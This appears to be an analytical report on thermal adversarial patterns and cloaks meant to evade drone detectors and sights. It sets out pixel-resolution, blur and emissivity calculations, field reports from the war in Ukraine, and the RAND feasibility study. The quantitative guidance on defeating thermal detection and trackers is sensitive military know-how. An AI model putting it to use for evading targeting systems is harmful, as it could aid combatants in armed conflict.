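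Enlarging the whole pattern gives better results. When Chen and colleagues increased the relative size of their patch from 0.18 to 0.28, ASR rose from 46.77% to 89.43%. Doubling the size of the bulb pattern also strengthened the attack, while halving it weakened the attack so much that Zhu and colleagues called this the limit of their attack. But these tests changed the size of the pattern relative to the person, and the torso limits how large the pattern can be. When a person walks away from the camera, both the person and the pattern become smaller in the image.

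In the drone simulations, a patch's size in pixels did not fully predict its effect. A patch 30 pixels wide, computed against YOLOv8, left that detector with an AP of 84.2% at 50 metres, 39.9% at 70 and 74.5% at 90. At 90 metres, cutting the width to 20 pixels raised AP to 98.6%, so the patch had almost no effect. The 6-pixel figure for the coat is also only a rough estimate for one pattern and one detector.

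Designing for longer distances might help more than enlarging the squares. The program for the 2026 coat only simulated people 2.5 to 5 metres away, which may partly explain the coat's weakness beyond 8 metres. Chen and colleagues blurred the patch on distant people during the search, which may help explain why their patch still worked well at 8 metres. No team has filmed two versions of the same garment, one designed for short range and the other for long range.

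Vehicles have room for much larger patterns than clothing does. A sticker 1 metre wide would span 6 pixels at about 127 metres on the street-image camera, and at nearly 900 metres through the 7° lens. If car stickers need about as many pixels as the coat's squares, distance is a much smaller obstacle for them than for clothing. Nobody knows how many pixels they need, because Zhu and colleagues tested them only at close range.

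### Lens blur, motion, air and compression

The pixel formula assumes a perfectly sharp image, but even an ideal lens spreads a point of light into a small disc. The disc's diameter is

2.44 × wavelength × f-number

where the f-number is the focal length divided by the width of the lens opening. At a wavelength of 10 micrometres and the Mavic 3T's f-number of 1.0, the disc is 24 micrometres across, or two pixels. For alternating warm and cool stripes on such a camera, lens blur and pixel averaging together leave about 90% of the contrast when each stripe spans 6 pixels, 79% at 3 pixels and 31% at 1. Real lenses do somewhat worse.

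A contrast of 90% is still high, so blur in the camera probably does not explain why the coat weakens at 8 metres. Zhu and colleagues attribute the weakening to the person appearing smaller, and a detector may respond differently to the same pattern at another scale. The image can also lose detail after it leaves the camera. For the 2022 shirt, the team shrank each image to 416 by 416 pixels before detection. If the team used the 45° lens and the cells were 1.5 cm wide, a cell at 7 metres spanned 1.6 pixels in the camera's image but about 1.1 in the detector's. That is close to the point where fine patterns blur away or, as Chen and colleagues warn, turn into false, coarser ones (aliasing).

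Enlarging the image in software cannot replace a longer lens. The Matrice 30 has a mode that outputs 1,280 by 1,024 pixels from the same thermal camera. This doubles the number of pixels across a square, but the lens is no sharper, so the real detail increases by much less than that.

Motion also blurs small features first. The sensor elements take time to warm and cool, and FLIR gives a time constant of under 8 milliseconds for the T630sc. If a camera with an 8-millisecond time constant turns at 30° per second, its view moves 4.2 milliradians in that time. This smears the image by about 3 pixels at 1.3 milliradians per pixel, and by about 22 pixels through the 7° lens. A narrow lens can therefore show a pattern at long range only if the camera is steady.

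Clear air matters much less at these distances. If 70% of the radiation gets through a kilometre of air, about 96% gets through 100 metres. Fog can block much more. If half the radiation gets through 50 metres of fog, 93% would get through 5 metres, about the distance of the coat's fog test, but only 25% would get through 100 metres. The fog would also dim the person's outline, so it would not necessarily favour the detector.

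If the detector runs on video sent from the drone, compression also tends to discard small, faint details. DJI gives a rate of 6 megabits per second for the Mavic 3T's thermal video. At 640 by 512 pixels and 30 frames per second, that is about 0.6 bits per pixel, compared with 8 before compression. A detector on board can avoid this loss by using the uncompressed image.

Large patterns seen from close up should survive compression well. Zhu and colleagues tested five defences, including JPEG compression, against the car stickers in simulation. The ASR stayed between 88.83% and 94.81% across the five, compared with 96.31% without a defence. That test did not cover patterns only a few pixels wide.

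### Mid-wave cameras

A pattern made for long-wave cameras may look different through a mid-wave one. The trials with the shirt, the coat and the car stickers used cameras that record wavelengths of about 7.5 to 14 micrometres. The DJI drones listed here also have uncooled microbolometers, so the difference matters mainly for larger and more expensive systems.

Patterns made by real temperature differences, such as those from bulbs or aerogel, should appear in both bands. Emissivity patterns are less predictable. Chen and colleagues designed AdvDyn only for the long-wave band, where its switchable array gives a contrast of about 2.6 degrees on a surface 8 degrees warmer than its surroundings. If its emissivity changed by only 0.1 in the mid-wave band, instead of 0.32, the contrast would be 0.8 degrees. If the emissivity did not change, the pattern would be invisible at any distance.

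Where a pattern keeps its contrast, a mid-wave camera may show it more sharply. At 4 micrometres and the same f-number, the blur disc is 10 micrometres across instead of 24. The camera could then resolve the pattern from farther away, but it would also give the detector a clearer outline of the person.

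## Field evidence from thermal sights and night-time drones

The trials and calculations so far have measured how well a pattern hides someone from detection software. In the field, that matters only if software is analysing the thermal image. Often a soldier is watching the screen instead, and may easily recognise a chequered figure with a warm head and legs as a person.

### Who reads the image

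*Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes a night in January 2025 near Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine. Maurin's unit faked a radio call from a trench and watched the trench through a drone's thermal camera. Two white silhouettes came out of a bunker with a third, unarmed person, and the unit concluded that Russian soldiers held the position. Because people did all the recognising, a pattern computed to fool a detector would have helped the Russians only if it also confused the people watching. No trial has measured whether such patterns do this.

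In a second arrangement, software marks possible targets and a person checks them. The benefit of a pattern then depends on how much the operator would notice without the software. Suppose the software finds 90% of people in ordinary clothes but only 20% of people in patterned coats, and that its misses are independent of the operator's.

| People the operator would notice unaided | Found in ordinary clothes | Found in patterned coats |
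|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 60% |
| 10% | 91% | 28% |

An attentive operator watching one screen still finds most of the people in coats, but one who watches many screens and relies on the detector's boxes misses far more of them. Operators could miss even more if they stop looking carefully at areas without a box.

If software selects the target itself, nobody is there to notice what it missed, so evading the detector could save the wearer's life. But a pattern that prevents detection may not stop software from tracking a target that a person has already chosen.

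### What software night drones carry

The best-documented example is the Lupynis-10-TFL-1-T, a Ukrainian first-person-view (FPV) attack drone, which a pilot steers through its onboard camera. 24 Канал's *Работает ночью и в условиях РЭБ* (2026) reports that it has a thermal camera and the TFL-1 guidance module, made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. According to the manufacturer's figures, the module can lock on to a target from 50 to 800 metres away and follow it until impact. A neural network recognises the object in the final part of the flight, and the operator can still correct the point of impact.

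The software therefore takes over late in the attack. *Ukrainian company TFL launches mass production of FPV drone targeting system TFL-1* (Anisimova, 2025) describes the module as striking targets that the operator has designated. By then someone has already found the target, so it is too late for a pattern that hides a person from a searching detector to prevent detection.

The 800-metre figure probably doesn't apply to people. If the camera showed as much detail as the Mavic 3T's, a standing person at that distance would be less than 2 pixels tall and a 4.6-metre car about 4 pixels long. At 50 metres, the person would be about 27 pixels tall.

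Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Companies The Fourth Law and Odd Systems Join Forces* (2026) reports that The Fourth Law is merging with Odd Systems, which makes the Lupynis camera. It reports that the companies' cameras and guidance modules are on hundreds of thousands of combat drones, and that more than 70 Ukrainian units use the guidance systems. The drone figure combines daytime cameras, thermal cameras and guidance modules, so it doesn't show how many drones run detection on thermal video. A night camera doesn't imply detection software either. Vivdych's *Ukraine's Bulava drone can now hunt in the dark* (2026) reports that every new batch of the Bulava strike drone will have a combined day-and-night camera, which a pilot can use without target-recognition software.

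Some evidence suggests that software also searches for targets. In *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, hit it, now without an operator"), Kuzakov and Martyshchenko quote a user who says that the software can put a box around a target a kilometre away before the operator has seen it. The headline suggests that some systems also attack without an operator. The user does not specify thermal video, so the quotation is weaker evidence about night-time searches than about daytime ones.

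The camera maker FLIR also promotes software that helps drones and missiles recognize, track and home in on targets. FLIR's *Mission‑Autonomous Pixel Lock for FPV Drones* calls a lock on chosen pixels a critical feature of current drones. This is a supplier's description, and it does not show which armed forces use the feature at night.

The available reports on thermal weapon sights describe people looking through them. In Militarnyi's *Deceptive defense*, an officer in Ukraine's 115th Mechanized Brigade stresses the need for more thermal drones and weapon sights, but the article doesn't mention detection software in either. Accounts of Russian night drones also describe human operators, who use thermal and ordinary cameras together. It is therefore unknown how often a computed adversarial pattern would encounter a detector at night, especially on Russian equipment.

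### Finding a target and keeping a lock

A simple tracker stores the pixels around the point that the operator chose, then searches each new frame for the area that differs least from the stored copy. It does not need to classify its target as a person, so it can follow a warm rock in the same way.

A pattern might even help such a tracker. The earlier example of pixels across a person's chest had an ordinary, a fully insulated and a partly insulated shirt. If the tracker places its stored copy one pixel too far to the side, the differences in grey level add up to:

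- 240 for the ordinary shirt
- 60 for the fully insulated shirt
- 420 for the partly insulated shirt

A larger total makes the error more obvious and the correct position easier to find. Plain insulation, which did poorly against detectors in the aerogel shirt trial, would therefore be the hardest for this tracker to follow, and the partly insulated shirt would be the easiest. The example shows why a high attack success rate (ASR) against a detector doesn't measure the chance of breaking a tracker's lock, although real trackers use more elaborate comparisons and the squares would blur together at longer range.

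The neural network that the Lupynis uses near the end of its flight might be more vulnerable, since a pattern is most visible at close range, but the pattern would have very little time to work. At its cruising speed of 60 km/h, the drone covers the last 8 metres, the distance at which the aerogel coat began to fail in trials, in about half a second. Even if recognition failed there, the drone would already be flying towards the wearer.

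### Thermal cloaks in Ukraine

Soldiers on both sides in Ukraine wear cloaks, ponchos and blankets that block body heat. Reports describe these as ways to reduce or hide heat, and none mentions a pattern computed to fool a detector. The results are still useful because they come from people whose lives depended on staying hidden from real drones at night.

The most widely reported failure happened near Lyman in May 2025. *Russian troops are hiding from Ukraine's deadly night-vision drones* (Euromaidan Press, 2025) describes Russian infantry approaching positions of Ukraine's 63rd Mechanized Brigade with thermal blankets over their shoulders. The blankets were colder than the foliage around them, so the brigade's drone pilots spotted the soldiers and attacked them with a barrage of FPV drones.

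A week later, Euromaidan Press's *Russia’s anti-drone cloaks are useless* (2025) quoted Hamish de Bretton-Gordon, a former British Army colonel, as saying that this contrast makes wearers easier to target. Trench Art's *Russian Troops' 'Huge-Ass Stupid' Thermal Blankets Backfired* also recounts the attack. All three articles quote or paraphrase the same joke by the brigade about "anti-drone raincoats", so they count as evidence of one incident.

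Trench Art describes a second incident, in which the 59th Assault Brigade attacked Russian soldiers in a field in the Donetsk region. It blames cheap blankets and contrasts a $4 version with effective equipment at $400. Euromaidan Press' *Russian troops can’t hide from Ukraine’s killer night drones* (2025) describes a night attack by the same brigade, probably the same incident, in which a drone operator took time to aim two grenades at crouching soldiers. The article also quotes advice that troops use blankets like those in first-aid kits. Price may matter, but neither account compares a cheap blanket with an expensive one under the same conditions.

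Other cloaks worked better. In *Deceptive defense*, Militarnyi describes small groups of soldiers in ponchos attacking Ukraine's 60th Mechanized Brigade at dawn. The ponchos reduced the soldiers' contrast with the ground, but the men remained clearly visible at medium and close range, and movement gave them away completely. Drones inflicted losses and the attack failed.

The officer from the neighbouring 115th Brigade was less dismissive and found people in such cloaks very hard to see. The wearers attacked in groups of two or three between about 4 and 7 in the morning. They listened for drones and lay down when one came near, but often gave themselves away by fidgeting.

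The two brigades' accounts could both be right. The same poncho can make someone hard to see when they lie still at a distance, yet fail when they walk nearby. Neither account gives a distance in metres or a temperature.

Shulman (2026), in *Плащі-невидимки та схованки*, gives the most detailed account of how cloaks affect movement. In autumn 2026, Russian soldiers near Dobropillia used them to cross open fields alone or in pairs, avoiding Ukrainian strongpoints. After a limited time, a cloak warmed up and became clearly visible to thermal drones. The wearer then had to shelter until it cooled, so a journey that normally took hours took several days or up to a week.

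Some of the soldiers got through. A Ukrainian battalion commander estimated that dozens of infiltrators were around the town, with fewer than 10 to 12 inside it. This is better evidence of partial success than a video of one soldier in a cloak, but it doesn't show how much the cloaks helped, because the soldiers also had morning and evening fog, moved in very small groups and often hid. The number who set out is unknown.

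Ukrainian volunteers make similar cloaks. Cooperativa.cl's *Capas antidrones ayudan a hacer "invisibles" a los soldados ucranianos* (2026) reports on a group led by a schoolteacher, Natalia Tjorzevska, who told the news agency EFE that the group now concentrates on cloaks. The article says the cloaks save lives by making soldiers invisible to Russian thermal drones, but it also describes a more modest aim of keeping in most of the body's heat so that drones can't easily detect the wearer. It gives no counts of soldiers detected with and without cloaks.

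Thermal concealment also does nothing against an ordinary camera. On a personal blog, Low (2026) describes a video of a drone killing a Russian in a "penguin poncho" in January 2026. The man is barely visible in the drone's thermal image, but the Ukrainians may have found him first with a daylight camera. This explanation is speculative and the source is weak, but the case shows why a death on video can't be blamed on a cloak's thermal performance without knowing how the target was first found.

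### Why the same cloak can work one night and fail the next

Insulation delays the escape of body heat but can't remove the heat, which has to leave through the cloak or through gaps, or else warm the wearer. Suppose a walking soldier loses 200 watts through a cloak with an area of 2 square metres, and each square metre gives off 12 watts for every degree it is warmer than the air. The outside of the cloak would settle about 8 degrees above the air temperature. At rest, with a loss of 70 watts, it would settle about 3 degrees above. This fits reports of cloaks that warm up on the march and cool during a stop.

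The radiation a cloak reflects also affects how it appears in a thermal sight. The next table applies the radiation balance to cloaks of different emissivity when the air, ground and foliage are at 10°C. Half of the reflected radiation comes from the ground and half from the sky, which is at −20°C when clear and 10°C under low cloud. For simplicity, every material has the same surface temperature, 18°C when the wearer is walking and 13°C at rest.

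| Outer surface | Walking, clear sky | Resting, clear sky | Walking, low cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloth (emissivity 0.95) | 17°C | 12°C | 18°C |
| Intermediate material (0.6) | 10°C | 7°C | 15°C |
| Foil (0.1) | −1°C | −2°C | 11°C |

Under a clear sky, foil appears 11 or 12 degrees colder than the foliage, like the cold spots near Lyman. Under low cloud, it nearly matches the foliage. The intermediate material matches for a walking soldier under a clear sky, but looks too cold when the soldier rests and too warm when cloud arrives. No fixed material matches in every case, and the reports rarely give the weather or the material, so they don't show which kind of cloak is best.

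The published cases are also a biased sample. Military units release videos of successful attacks, and a drone that misses a hidden soldier produces no such video. Footage from the opposing side therefore over-represents failed concealment. Reports that rely on the people who make or issue cloaks have the opposite bias, because those people have reasons to emphasise success.

### Nets, screens and heated decoys

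Reports on nets and screens are less detailed. Turner Shaw, writing in Small Wars Journal (2026), warns that camouflage nets tear and calls traditional concealment highly fallible against drones with thermal cameras. Low also mentions Russian experiments with wearing the small pop-up tents that campers use as toilets. The tents trap heat, but wind catches them and drags the wearer around. An instructor still judged the tent "not too bad". Neither Shaw nor Low measures how much a net or tent reduces the chance of detection.

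A decoy, by contrast, has to attract attention. Finabel (2025), a European organisation for cooperation between armies, lists fidelity, placement and cost as the main factors in its success. Fidelity includes heat, visible appearance, radio emissions and radar. A decoy vehicle with no warm engine might fool a daytime camera but fail at night. Keeping even 2 square metres of its surface 10 degrees warmer than the air would take about 240 watts at the rate of heat loss used for the cloak.

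*The Strategic Role Of Decoys In The Conflict In Ukraine* reports that Ukraine uses decoys that imitate the visual, thermal and radar signatures of real equipment. It also notes that Russia claimed to have destroyed more HIMARS, an American rocket launcher, than Ukraine had received. Russia may have hit decoys and counted them as launchers, or it may have exaggerated its reports. The claim can't be used to calculate a success rate for heated decoys, also because it doesn't separate the effect of heat from that of shape or radar signature.

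The best figures on decoys concern radar, not thermal sensors. Maurin cites media reports that unarmed drones made up half of the swarms Russia launched at Ukraine. These drones carry a lens that imitates the radar echo of an armed drone. Each costs under $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs several hundred thousand dollars or more, so a decoy can be worth its price even if it works only some of the time.

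Maurin observed human soldiers reacting to the fake radio call, but he describes the effect of deception on automated classifiers as a proposal. He also expects a system trained on confirmed decoys to recognise them later. His company, Fog Defence, sells decoys, so he has a commercial interest in the idea, though both cautions go against that interest.

A cloak is meant to make the wearer match the background in a thermal image, which makes the wearer harder for both people and software to detect. A decoy adds something that both should recognise, so a good decoy may fool a detector more reliably if the detector works well. A computed pattern usually depends on strong contrast within the target, so it can't also match the background everywhere.

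### Adaptiv, a vehicle with a chosen thermal shape

BAE Systems tried to combine hiding and imitation in a system called Adaptiv, which its Swedish branch presented in 2011. Hexagonal tiles on the outside of an armoured vehicle heat or cool individually. Cameras on the vehicle record the thermal background, and the tiles reproduce it so the vehicle blends in. The tiles can also show a stored image, such as the outline of a car.

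The company demonstrated the tiles on one side of a CV90, a tracked armoured vehicle, and released thermal images in which the vehicle faded into the background or looked like a car. The demonstration showed that the hardware could form a recognisable thermal picture on a real vehicle, but not how often the tiles would fool observers or detectors from several directions, or while the vehicle was moving and heating up.

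Adaptiv has the same basic hardware as AdvDisplay, but it was meant to show something that would look natural to a person or machine reading the image, rather than to lower a detector's score.

A false car outline made of tiles could remain recognisable after the individual tiles had blurred together. On the Mavic 3T's camera, a tile 15 cm wide would shrink to a single pixel at about 114 metres, but a car 4.6 metres long would still span about 12 pixels at 300 metres. The outline would also need to look right against its surroundings, since a car in the middle of a forest may attract attention.

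### Claims of battlefield survival

Chen and colleagues claim that AdvDyn improves the "battlefield survivability of military assets" and could transform attacks on detectors in combat. Their filmed results come from individual people. They tested beyond 15 metres, but give success rates by distance only for 2 to 8 metres. They tested overhead views of 45 and 60 degrees on their own images, but only in simulation. They did not test a military vehicle, a drone, a tracker or a human observer.

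A soldier's survival depends on more than the detector. Suppose an enemy finds 95% of ordinary soldiers and hits half of those, or 47.5% of the total. If a pattern cuts the share found to 60%, as in the earlier example with an attentive operator, it hits 30%. The pattern would still be worthwhile in that case, but nobody has measured any of these numbers for AdvDyn, and they could be worse if the pattern attracted the operator's attention.

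One precedent for the claim is *Developing Imperceptible Adversarial Patches to Camouflage Military Assets* (Wise and Plested, 2022), which describes visible-light patches designed to hide aircraft from detectors while remaining hard for people to notice. The patches reduced average precision (AP) from almost 100% to 6.7%, while a plain white patch reduced it to 68.6%. The team tested five photographs, computing a separate patch for each and adding it digitally.

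Wise and Plested, however, used a strict measure. They averaged results over confidence thresholds of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.001, because a military needs a patch that suppresses even weak detections. The aerogel coat trial used a threshold of 0.7, which makes it easier for an attack to count as a success.

Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) at RAND, an American research organisation, were much more sceptical in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*. They judged that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to American military systems than academic research implies, because such attacks require too much knowledge and cheaper conventional methods often work better.

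In their main physical test, a drone filmed a Jeep in a desert landscape from heights of up to 120 metres, with printed patches on the Jeep or along its route. The team had full access to the three detectors it attacked, which is the best case for an attacker. When added digitally, the patches lowered detection to nearly zero. On real video, the printed patches disrupted the bounding boxes around the Jeep at lower heights but stopped working above about 30 metres, where the camera could no longer show the pattern clearly. This supports the concern about range from the thermal trials.

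The study by Zhang and colleagues is still only indirect evidence about thermal patterns, because its patches were colourful prints for an ordinary camera. It also examined radar images and intercepted speech, but not thermal images. Zhang and colleagues do not report miss rates by height. None of the three detectors had a category for Jeeps, and one often labelled the vehicle as a building even without a patch.

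Zhang and colleagues suggest that an effective patch might have to be as large as a football field. That estimate applies to surveillance from great distances, and their illustration shows an aircraft about 250 km away. An FPV drone comes much closer, so the estimate is little help in judging whether a patterned coat or car could affect it.

They also calculate that a patch with a 99% success rate would still let the detector find the vehicle every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames per second. This assumes that successive frames are independent. If they aren't, the gaps between detections could be much longer.

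The argument about knowledge is less clear than the one about range. In a separate test with small photographs, attacks lowered a classifier's accuracy from 73% to 8% when the attacker knew everything about it and to 18% when the attacker knew almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the difference may be small because the photographs were unusually similar. The aerogel coat supports their general warning better than this test does, because it worked less well against unfamiliar detectors.

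In a speech test, lowering the sampling rate, a conventional method, worked better than a computed attack. Software identified the speaker in 82% of normal recordings, 70% of recordings with a computed disturbance and 32% of recordings at a reduced sampling rate. Thermal clothing may be different. In the aerogel shirt trial, the computed pattern fooled a detector far more often than uniform insulation did. The advantage of a plain cloak is that it might also work against a human observer.

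Zhang and colleagues expect a defender who discovers an attack to train against it quickly. In a radar simulation, reflectors placed on vehicles lowered detection accuracy from 57% to 32%, and retraining restored it to 56%. Retraining was much less effective against the thermal coat, which still had an attack success rate of 75% in simulation. A successful attack is also hard to discover if it leaves no sign other than the missed target.

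*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) agrees that academic attacks often ignore operational conditions and may fail in practice. It adds that an attacker with access to the computer system can often do more by attacking it directly. It cites a 2022 work by Zhang et al., probably the RAND study, so its support may not be fully independent.

None of the combat reports discussed here describes a computed thermal pattern, so they can't directly support or refute the AdvDyn claim. This doesn't rule out combat use, because an army would have good reason to keep a working pattern secret, and soldiers might never learn why one had failed.

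### Sensors that look for camouflage

An opponent can also make thermal camouflage less useful by adding other cameras. In *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) put three kinds of camera on a drone to find camouflaged vehicles. One records heat. Another records 25 narrow bands of red and near-infrared light, which can separate a painted net from real leaves even when both look green. The third measures polarisation, the direction in which light waves vibrate. Smooth artificial surfaces often change polarisation more than vegetation does.

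Each of the three cameras has its own detector. The program first looks for overlapping boxes from two of the detectors, then checks them against the third. This avoids having to line up the images exactly, which is difficult when the cameras have different lenses and resolutions.

The team collected 3,726 sets of images showing five types of camouflaged vehicle. The combined system reached an AP of 82.7%, averaged over the types, and took 16 milliseconds per set. The vehicles filled only 0.014% to 0.031% of the image. In a thermal image of 640 by 512 pixels, that would be about 45 to 100 pixels, or a square 7 to 10 pixels wide. A sticker covering a third of such a vehicle would be only a few pixels across.

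These results concern ordinary camouflage, such as nets and coatings, and do not measure performance against computed adversarial patterns. A thermal pattern does not necessarily fool the other two cameras, and a coat or sticker made from unusual material might add another detectable feature.

The method loses much of its advantage at night. Two of the cameras need reflected light, so in darkness the drone would depend mainly on its thermal camera unless it carried a lamp. Wang and colleagues designed the system to keep working when some cameras provide no useful image, but the combined AP doesn't measure its performance at night.

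Radar would be more useful after dark. Zhang and colleagues recommend combining different kinds of sensor because an attack designed for one would probably not fool the others. They also warn that a simple majority vote among sensors can fail. In a fatal 2018 accident involving an Uber self-driving car, two of the car's three types of sensor failed to detect a pedestrian correctly. The software changed its classification of her at least six times in 5.6 seconds and discarded the record of her previous movements each time. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping a continuous record of each object, however the software labels it. A military system built this way could keep tracking a warm shape that it no longer classified as a person.
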